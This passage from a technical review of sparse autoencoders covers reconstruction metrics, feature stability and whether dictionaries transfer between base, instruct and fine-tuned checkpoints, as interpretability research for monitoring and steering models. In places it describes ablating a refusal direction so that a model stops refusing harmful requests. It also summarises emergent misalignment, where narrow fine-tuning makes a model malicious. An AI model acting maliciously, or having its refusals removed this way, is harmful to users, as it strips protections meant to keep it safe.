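FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

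FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models, with 64 active features per token and mostly five seeds per model. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose dictionaries had an FVU of 0.00037, which means they explained 99.96% of the variance. But PC1 held 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% outside it. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the dictionaries missed a third of the variance outside PC1.

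| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen dictionaries have the best ordinary FVU in the table but are the worst outside PC1. The Gemma 2 9B dictionaries have the worst ordinary FVU. Ordinary FVU can also rank methods wrongly on a single model. Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's activations before training, rescaling them so that all directions had similar variance. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% but made ordinary FVU 2.4 times as large.

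Massive activations also worsen the problem that Gao and colleagues found with the zero point of loss recovered. Removing PC1 alone from Qwen-2.5-7B raised its loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so much of an SAE's loss recovered probably comes from restoring that one direction. Delta loss is more informative here. The Qwen dictionary raised the loss by 0.115, about as much as the Gemma Scope dictionary at the start of this section, which explains only 75% of the variance.

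The length of the test texts also matters, because the first token makes up a larger share of a short text. Delisle and Tan tested a released Pythia-160M dictionary on contexts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. FVU was 0.024 on the short contexts and 0.119 on the long ones, while FVU outside PC1 hardly changed (0.194 and 0.178). They trained their own dictionaries on texts of at most 128 tokens, so the ratios in the table may be higher than they would be for ordinary long documents.

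Even the way the code averages FVU can change the result. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a variance of 1 and an error of 0.3, and one massive token has a variance of 9,901 and an error of 1. Dividing the total error by the total variance gives an FVU of 0.003. Some evaluation code instead computes the ratio for each token and then averages the ratios, which gives 0.30 and is also called FVU.

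### Released suites

Delisle and Tan ran the same comparison on public dictionaries. Where the trainers had excluded special tokens or normalised the activations, Delisle and Tan did too. In this table, the ratio is again FVU outside PC1 divided by ordinary FVU.

| Suite | Model tested | Median ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 2.2 |
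| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Pythia (one dictionary) | Pythia-160M | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B base | 98.8 | 220 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | Qwen3-8B base | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The factor of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 comes from only one of the five model sizes, Gemma 3 1B. The ratio there is about 2.1 or 2.2 at layers 7 and 13 and about 1.35 at layer 22. For one layer 7 dictionary, FVU was 0.06 overall and 0.13 outside PC1. Users of the larger models would have to measure their own ratios. Gemma Scope's median ratio is low, but the ratio is 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model and 1.56 at layer 21 of the 9B model. Both are middle layers, which people often choose for steering.

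Qwen-Scope's reconstruction scores depend heavily on which tokens are included. The Qwen Team did not publish its cutoff for filtering out extreme activations, so Delisle and Tan tried several. At layer 18, with k = 50, removing activations more than five times the median length took out 0.8% of the tokens. Ordinary FVU then rose from 0.23 to 0.33, but FVU outside PC1 fell from 20.8 to 0.34. Ordinary FVU was therefore better with every token included, even though the reconstruction outside PC1 was far worse than guessing the mean.

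If a dictionary was trained without certain tokens, it is safer to leave the model's activations on those tokens unchanged than to replace them with reconstructions. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 dictionaries without extreme activations and then used the reconstructions on every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard dictionary.

Measuring FVU outside PC1 takes little compute and no training. The user collects activations (Delisle and Tan used 50,000), subtracts their mean and computes PC1. They then remove the PC1 part from both the activations and the errors and recalculate FVU. The activations should come from the tokens the user will steer or monitor. In GPT-2, dropping the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, so the problem almost disappears, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

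### Why the most important features may be accidents

Massive activations also affect which features look important. Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan searched for matches to each dictionary's 50 highest-ranked features in dictionaries trained with other seeds, counting two features as a match when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

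In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models showed the same pattern. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match, well above the rate for the whole dictionary.

This happens because TopK limits how many features fire but not how large their values are. Suppose an activation is (10, 0, 0), entirely along PC1. One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it perfectly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a value of 8.33, also reconstruct it perfectly because their second coordinates cancel. Training with another seed might produce (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. All three solutions have zero error and fit within a budget of two features, so training doesn't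 favor any of them. Each feature in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the other, so they don't count as matches.

This also explains why such features look important. Removing the first feature of a pair changes the reconstruction to (5, −6.67, 0). This halves the PC1 signal and adds a large value in a coordinate where the original had none. Delisle and Tan found that the second effect causes most of the damage. In four of the models, removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

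An L1 penalty does distinguish between the solutions, because the values add up to 10 for the single feature and 16.7 for each pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or error. Dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty had match rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models they tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had the same problem as TopK in the models with a dominant PC1. The main public suites use TopK or JumpReLU, so the problem matters to anyone borrowing a dictionary from them.

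The two-feature example is probably only part of the explanation. With the penalty, most of GPT-2's top 50 features were still partly aligned with PC1, and the dictionary had about 1,300 such features, compared with 65 without it. The penalty made these features consistent between seeds but did not replace them with a single feature.

The ablation method also matters. On GPT-2, when Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's non-zero values with other values it normally takes, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure to only 28%.

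### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting each activation's PC1 component, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction also improved, mostly in Qwen-2.5-7B. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 5% or less in the other models. The increase in loss caused by the SAE fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the others. Part of the gain comes from making more features available for other directions. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the standard dictionaries for three of the models were partly aligned with PC1. The repair did not make the dictionaries more consistent overall, since between 44% and 68% of all features had a match afterwards, about the same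 as before.

Someone with a borrowed dictionary cannot retrain it this way, but can get much of the benefit by changing how the features are ranked. Delisle and Tan left out every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was 0.01 or more. This removed 0.7% to 4% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. On GPT-2, ignoring the first token when computing the ranking raised the match rate from 5.5% to 70%.

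Users of Gemma Scope may still need this check. Gemma 2's good results came from ranking features by ablation, but many researchers use gradients because they are faster. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by multiplying each one's value by its gradient, the share of Gemma 2 9B's top 50 features that had a match fell from 92% to 16%.

They also tested whether the filtered ranking helps with steering. They chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and edited them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the filtered ranking, they worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, they worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

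Monitoring seems much less affected. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features, chosen for how well they separated the classes in tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. Removing PC1 before training the SAE changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

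## Using a dictionary on a different checkpoint

The belief that a base model's dictionary also works on the instruct version goes back to 2024, when an interpretability team published preliminary tests on three pairs of models. Two pairs passed and one failed badly. People still rely on the result because a dictionary for the exact checkpoint often doesn't exist. For example, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) applies base dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B to the instruct models. It justifies this on the grounds that steering with the features worked and that the publishers of both suites report good transfer.

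### The 2024 tests

The researchers trained one dictionary on each base model and one on each instruct model, using a middle layer of the residual stream and text from the Pile. They then ran each dictionary on the other model's activations. These are their results for the instruct models, excluding unusually large activations (under 1% of the total).

| Instruct model | Dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | Explained variance |
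|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Its own | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Its own | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Its own | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral's instruct model, the dictionary trained on the base model recovers almost as much of the loss as the instruct model's own dictionary, but it explains clearly less of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises from 0.308 to 0.391, an increase of about 27%, even though the base dictionary uses more features per token.

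The formula for loss recovered explains the difference. Mistral's loss was 1.70 when it ran normally, 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstruction and 10.37 with the activation deleted:

loss recovered = (10.37 − 1.80) ÷ (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 ÷ 8.67 = 0.988

This is the zero-point problem Gao and colleagues described. The denominator is so large that an extra 0.1 of loss lowers the score by only 1.2 percentage points. If the base dictionary had raised the loss by 0.20 instead of 0.10, its score would still have been 97.7%.

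In Qwen, the dictionary trained on the base model recovers more of the loss than the instruct model's own dictionary but explains 17 percentage points less of the variance. The extra error apparently falls on parts of the activation that matter little for predicting ordinary text, but those parts could still matter a lot for detecting refusals.

Loss recovered can also stay high on conversations when a dictionary raises the loss substantially. The researchers had Mistral's instruct model answer about 50 instructions and measured the loss on its replies. The loss was only 0.16, because a model predicts its own replies well. The base model's dictionary raised it to 0.49, about three times as high, but loss recovered was still 97.4%. The instruct model's own dictionary did almost as badly, with a loss of 0.46, probably because it too was trained only on text from the Pile.

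Gemma v1 2B failed by every measure. The researchers say this is because further training had changed its weights far more than those of the other models they compared.

The unusually large activations were a problem in all three pairs. In Mistral's instruct model, they occur on about 0.2% of tokens, of which roughly half are start tokens and nearly all the rest are newlines. Putting them back into the average raised the base dictionary's squared error from 1,327 to 724,350 but lowered loss recovered only to 98.4%. Many chat templates put newlines around the markers for each turn, so a monitor that reads activations there could run into this problem often.

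A short round of further training fixed most of this. The researchers trained the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of the instruct model's activations, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary. With every token included, the retrained dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance with an L0 of 86, while the instruct model's own dictionary explained 69.4% with an L0 of 101. The researchers didn't check whether the features were still interpretable.

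### New text and a new model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six newer models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained a TopK dictionary on each base model at each of three layers, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

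They then measured FVU in three settings: the base model on SlimPajama, the base model on real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the instruct model on the same conversations. The first two settings differ only in the text, and the last two differ only in the model.

Changing the text raised FVU by about 5%, and changing the model raised it by another 2–3%, so the text had about twice the effect of the checkpoint. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original FVU. Someone who gets a poor score when testing a base dictionary on an instruct model may be attributing it to the model when the text is the larger cause.

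Dictionaries that Galichin and colleagues trained on the instruct models did about 9% better than the borrowed ones, with only a quarter as many training tokens. The gap might have been wider with equal training. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

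### Do the features keep their meaning?

One explanation for successful transfer is that further training barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and instruct versions of each model on the same SlimPajama tokens. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. They computed two ratios on these diverging tokens:

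explained ratio = ‖x_instruct − SAE(x_instruct)‖² ÷ ‖x_instruct − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = features active in both models ÷ features active in either model

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the instruct activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that further training mostly reuses existing features in new situations instead of creating new ones. They call this feature drift.

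I would expect the same low overlap if the dictionary simply fitted these tokens badly.

A TopK dictionary always returns 100 features. If an activation contains something the dictionary never learned, the encoder picks whichever features come closest, and these will probably differ from the ones that fired in the base model.

Galichin and colleagues rule this out because FVU rose only 7–9%, but that figure is an average over all tokens, and only about one in seven tokens diverge. If the new model raised the average FVU by 0.03 and the whole increase fell on 15% of tokens with typical variance, FVU on those tokens would rise by 0.2, a much worse fit.

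The explained ratio doesn't show how well the dictionary fits either, because its denominator grows as the two activations move apart. If the ratio is 0.5 and the two activations have equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.9 makes the squared distance between them 20% of their squared length. The dictionary then misses 10% of the squared length, which is a good fit. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the squared distance equals the squared length, and the dictionary misses half.

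Low overlap can also occur when the fit is good and the meaning has hardly changed. In the toy dictionary from the first section, token A has the activation (2, 4), and feature 3 is active because it has the highest score, 4.4. Suppose further training moves the activation to (1, 4.2). Feature 2 is now active instead, with a score of 4.2 against 3.96 for feature 3. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the dictionary reconstructs both fairly well, but they share no active feature. Real dictionaries contain many features that point in similar directions, so this probably explains some of the turnover.

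Galichin and colleagues' best evidence for drift is a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction by taking the instruct model's average activation on harmful instructions at the last token before the reply and subtracting its average on harmless ones. They then ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more they fire on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once with the instruct model's activations and once with the base model's. For each ranking, they rebuilt the refusal direction as closely as they could from the decoder directions of the top 64 features.

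| | Features picked on the instruct model | Features picked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of its squared length captured | 26% | 12% |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts after removing the rebuilt direction | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

Only 5 of the 64 features were in both lists. The result is encouraging for steering, because a dictionary trained without activations from the instruct model contained directions that control that model's refusals.

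It is weaker evidence that the features were repurposed. The target direction came from the instruct model, so features picked on that model had an advantage. The instruct model's prompts also used its chat template, while the base model's were the instruction followed by a newline, so some of the 59 features that changed may be responding to the template. Running the instruct model without its template would help separate the template's effect from the checkpoint's. Galichin and colleagues also don't describe what the 64 features respond to in either model, and without that we can't say that a feature has a new use. Even the better version is missing about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length, which may be due as much to the training text as to the checkpoint.

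### Later layers and longer training

Transfer tends to get worse in later layers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model and dictionaries trained on the instruct model were each inserted into the instruct model at six layers. The two kinds did almost equally well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but at layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the instruct dictionary did, both on ordinary text and on the model's replies to instructions.

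They tested no layers between 23 and 27, so the problem could start anywhere in that range. Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than about three quarters of the way through their models, so their good results don't cover the last layers either.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They trained the model for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written, and compared it with a copy trained for equally long on real text. They kept the original dictionaries fixed. Relative to the copy, reconstruction hardly changed at layer 5, but was moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19, where the gap grew with each round. This training is harsher than most fine-tuning, and they trained each series of models only once, but the result is a reason to repeat any transfer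 test after a model update.

They also tested the kind of repair that the 2024 team used, training the dictionary further on each new version. This restored most of the reconstruction quality. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, it didn't restore the usefulness of single features. Classifiers that could use the whole code did about as well as in the comparison model, but those limited to one, two or five features still did worse. In Gemma 2 2B, the repair fixed most of this problem.

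Gupte, Cai and colleagues explain the result with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE without an activation function. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The concept's code is (1, 0), and the first feature detects it perfectly. If the dictionary is rotated to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the code becomes (0.6, −0.8). The concept is now spread over two features, and neither detects it cleanly. The reconstruction is still perfect, so reconstruction error can't be used to distinguish the two dictionaries. A sparsity penalty limits such rotations in a real SAE but doesn't rule them out.

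### Fine-tuning for one task

Even a little training on a single task can change which features fire. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B instruct, each on one task, and tracked the changes using the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries made for the original model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and each fine-tuned copy at the end of training, measured with the 262k-wide dictionary.

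| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged while the codes differ a lot, especially at layer 22, possibly because activations share a large constant part that keeps their cosine similarity high even when the rest changes. For example, if an activation moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.99. If the decoder bias accounts for the constant 10 and each of the other two coordinates has its own feature, the code moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the similarity between the codes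 is 0. A high raw cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a feature will transfer. A low similarity between codes doesn't prove that transfer failed either, because the model may have changed in ways the dictionary describes correctly.

A very low raw similarity is still a useful warning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compares Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics with Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned to write Python.

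| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Delta loss, base model → fine-tuned model | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base model → fine-tuned model | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The last row is the most useful for someone who cares about one feature. For each sampled feature, the researchers computed the correlation between its values in the two models on the same tokens. In Gemma, about 10% of these features had a correlation above 0.8, so a few features may carry over even when the dictionary as a whole is useless.

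Python training may not be why the dictionary failed on the Python version of Gemma. That version was fine-tuned from the instruct model, and the 2024 team had already found that Gemma v1's base dictionary fails on the instruct model. The researchers also tested both models on the dictionaries' original training text, not on mathematics or code, so the Mistral result may be too optimistic for the task that model was fine-tuned for.

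### Pruned models

Pruning seems to do less damage. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights in the attention modules and MLPs of Gemma 2 2B. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original Gemma Scope dictionary explained 86.7% of the pruned model's variance, and a new dictionary trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. But the original raised the loss from 3.125 to only 3.234, while the new one raised it to 3.297. As with Qwen 1.5, which dictionary is better depends on the measure.

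Their MLP results are less reliable. The pruned model's own loss should be the same whichever dictionary they test, but it is 5.056 in the original dictionary's column and 3.125 in the others. They probably ran the original dictionary's test on a different model or with different settings. The residual stream comparison doesn't have this problem, though its two dictionaries were still trained on different text.

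### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is probably the best example of a dictionary working on a checkpoint it wasn't trained on. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They trained the dictionary on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text, and applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.

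They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

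The rise in the feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided some of the usual risks of transfer. They compared two post-trained models with each other, so if the dictionary overestimated a feature's activation by 0.3 in both, the error cancelled out. They also chose features by their effect on the models they were studying, rather than assuming that a feature meant the same thing as in the base model. A user who sets a fixed alarm threshold from base-model data has neither protection.

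They expect standard SAEs to work here partly because the fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from two models at once. The toxic persona feature also misses some misalignment. It was not very active in some models they fine-tuned on human-written data, though these models gave misaligned, often slightly incoherent answers.

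Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had more limited success running Qwen-Scope's dictionary for the Qwen3-1.7B base model on the instruct version. Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal and tested it on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Steering with the feature made a refusal opening the most likely first word in all 30. But when Kazei pushed the model towards refusing, only about a third of such openings became full refusals, and inserting the opening words directly into the reply worked just as well. Testing only the first word would have greatly overstated how well the dictionary transferred.

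### Testing a dictionary on a new checkpoint

A user can run most of the necessary checks in one session with the old checkpoint, the new one and about 50,000 tokens of text. Half the text should resemble the dictionary's training text, and the other half should come from the intended task, formatted as chat for the new model.

The first step is to run both checkpoints on exactly the same tokens and save the activations at the dictionary's site, which gives a pair for each token. The user can then calculate

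relative change = average of ‖x_new − x_old‖² ÷ average of ‖x_old − mean of x_old‖²

This is more informative than raw cosine similarity because subtracting the mean removes the constant part of the activations. If one direction dominates the variance, it should also be removed, as in the check for massive activations. If the relative change is well below the dictionary's normal FVU, the activations have changed by less than the dictionary's usual reconstruction error. The next two measurements matter more if the change is large.

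The next check is to measure FVU in the three settings that Galichin and colleagues used, which separates the effect of new text from the effect of a new model. FVU needs a separate figure for each type of token: start tokens, template markers, newlines, the user's words and the model's reply. If all tokens have similar variance, an FVU of 0.2 on 95% of them and 1.2 on the other 5% averages to 0.25, which looks harmless. But if the 5% are the template tokens just before the reply, the dictionary is useless on the tokens where Galichin and colleagues measured refusal.

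The third measurement is the overlap of active features on each pair, and it needs a control. For each token, the user adds random noise to the old activation, as large as the difference between the two checkpoints, and counts how many features change. The results matter most for the tokens whose activations changed most between checkpoints.

| FVU on these tokens | Overlap between checkpoints | Overlap after noise | Likely explanation |
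|---|---|---|---|
| About normal | High | High | Mostly the same features fire as before |
| About normal | Low | High | The new model uses different features |
| About normal | Low | Low | Small changes are enough to swap features, so the overlap says little |
| Much higher | Low | High or low | The dictionary fits the new model poorly |

The last step is to check the specific feature the user wants. If its meaning hasn't changed, its activations on the same tokens should correlate strongly between the two checkpoints. A low correlation isn't always bad, since a refusal feature may rightly fire on harmful requests only after safety training. In either case, the user should collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly in the new model, along with some that activate it more weakly, and describe what they have in common without looking at the old label.

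For steering, the user also has to change the feature in the new model and read complete replies. Comparing which words the decoder direction promotes in each model is a poor substitute. The researchers who tested the Mistral and Gemma fine-tunes made this comparison and got an average similarity of 0.95 even for the failed Gemma dictionary. They later realised that, because both calculations used the same decoder direction, they had mostly measured how little the models' output weights had changed.

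## Checking whether the training text covers the concept

A dictionary can load correctly and fit the checkpoint well but still lack a usable feature for the concept its user cares about, often because the concept was rare in the training text. Most public suites were trained on general pretraining text or web pages, which contain plenty of French and Python but few conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

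### How frequency decides which features exist

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of the process. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens. Without a feature for it, each appearance adds 1 to the reconstruction error. With a feature, the error is zero and each appearance adds only the sparsity penalty λ, so the feature lowers the average loss by

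p × (1 − λ)

A dictionary with N features therefore reaches the lowest loss by covering the N most frequent concepts. Suppose λ is 0.1. If refusals appear on one token in 100,000 of web text, a refusal feature lowers the loss by 0.000009. If they appear on one token in 1,000 of chat text, it lowers the loss by 0.0009, and the dictionary would leave it out only if at least N other concepts were more frequent than that.

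A common concept can also take up more than one feature. Some concepts vary over a continuous range, like the points on a circle, and training can keep lowering the loss by covering the range with more features. In one simulation where only one concept was of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained small SAEs on points that also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping.

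Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept's frequency in the training text affects whether a dictionary has a feature for it, using dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model prompts that named a concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of their descriptions picked out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

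"Scaling Monosemanticity" took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that still fire). The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

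A user can do a quick check by counting how often the words that signal a concept appear in a sample of the training text. If they appear 50 times in 10 million tokens, or once in 200,000, a dictionary with 16,000 features probably has no feature for the concept, while one with 262,000 has roughly an even chance of having one. If the training text is private, the user can count in a public collection of similar text instead. The estimate is rough because Templeton and colleagues tested much larger dictionaries and only concepts with one-word names.

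The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own pretraining text, so the results don't show whether a concept's frequency in one or the other mattered. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of features. In the paper's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Refusals in web text and chat text

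In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) addressed the first question by training two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with text from the Pile and the other with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and a ReLU activation function, and each was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers put the Pile documents in Qwen's chat format, so both sets of training text contained the template's markers.

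| Training text | Test text | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 96.2% | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 95.1% | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 93.7% | 0.62 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 97.1% | 0.28 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary does worse on the text the other was trained on, but someone who saw only the second row would probably use the Pile dictionary on chats.

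The difference is much larger for refusals. Using the method from the previous section, Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They passed the same activations through each dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions for the two groups. The direction from the LMSYS dictionary was much closer to the true one. When they rebuilt the direction from a limited number of features, they needed more than 32 from the Pile dictionary to approximate it better than a single LMSYS feature did.

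The two dictionaries also had different kinds of features. In the LMSYS dictionary, the two features that contributed most to the refusal direction fire on the template markers at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. In the Pile dictionary, the top feature often fires at the end of the assistant's reply, and the next fires on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The single Pile feature closest to the refusal direction fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues think it represents harm in general, which is far more common in web text than harmful instructions are.

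They also tested steering on 100 harmful instructions by removing one feature's direction from every layer and token. Removing the LMSYS feature stopped more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They measured only refusals, and checked that the model still worked by reading some of the replies.

Finally, they trained two more dictionaries on the base model, one on chat text and one on the Pile, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model dictionary trained on chat text reconstructed the direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, and it had a single feature closer to the direction than any in the other dictionary. For this concept, matching the text mattered more than matching the checkpoint. Galichin and colleagues later compared text and checkpoint in six models, and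 their results also suggest that text matters more.

A dictionary with "instruct" in its name may therefore be a worse choice for studying refusals than a base-model dictionary trained on conversations. He, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs on educational web pages, so these SAEs pair an instruct model with non-conversational text, the combination that did worse here.

The study used one model with half a billion parameters, one SAE design, and one training run per condition at a single sparsity setting. Another seed could considerably change the count of 32 features. A wider dictionary trained on the Pile might also have contained a refusal feature, and Kissane and colleagues suggested testing this possibility on Gemma Scope.

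### Evidence from other models

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to a replication on a larger release. It describes further training of Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 on LMSYS conversations, after which the cosine similarity between the true and reconstructed refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. This improvement is larger than the researchers' word "slight" suggests, because even with the best possible rescaling, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 misses 26% of the target's squared length, compared with 4% at 0.98.

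On the model's own replies, the increase in loss was about four to seven times as large with the original dictionaries as with the retrained ones, although loss recovered was at least 98% for both. Retraining adapted the dictionaries to the instruct model as well as to chat text, so the change of text may explain only part of the improvement.

A very wide dictionary may depend less on training text that resembles the text being studied. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on pretraining text and still found features that controlled misalignment in chats. But the quotes that activate their toxic persona feature are probably common in pretraining text, so the result is weaker evidence that such a dictionary would cover concepts that occur mainly in conversations with an assistant.

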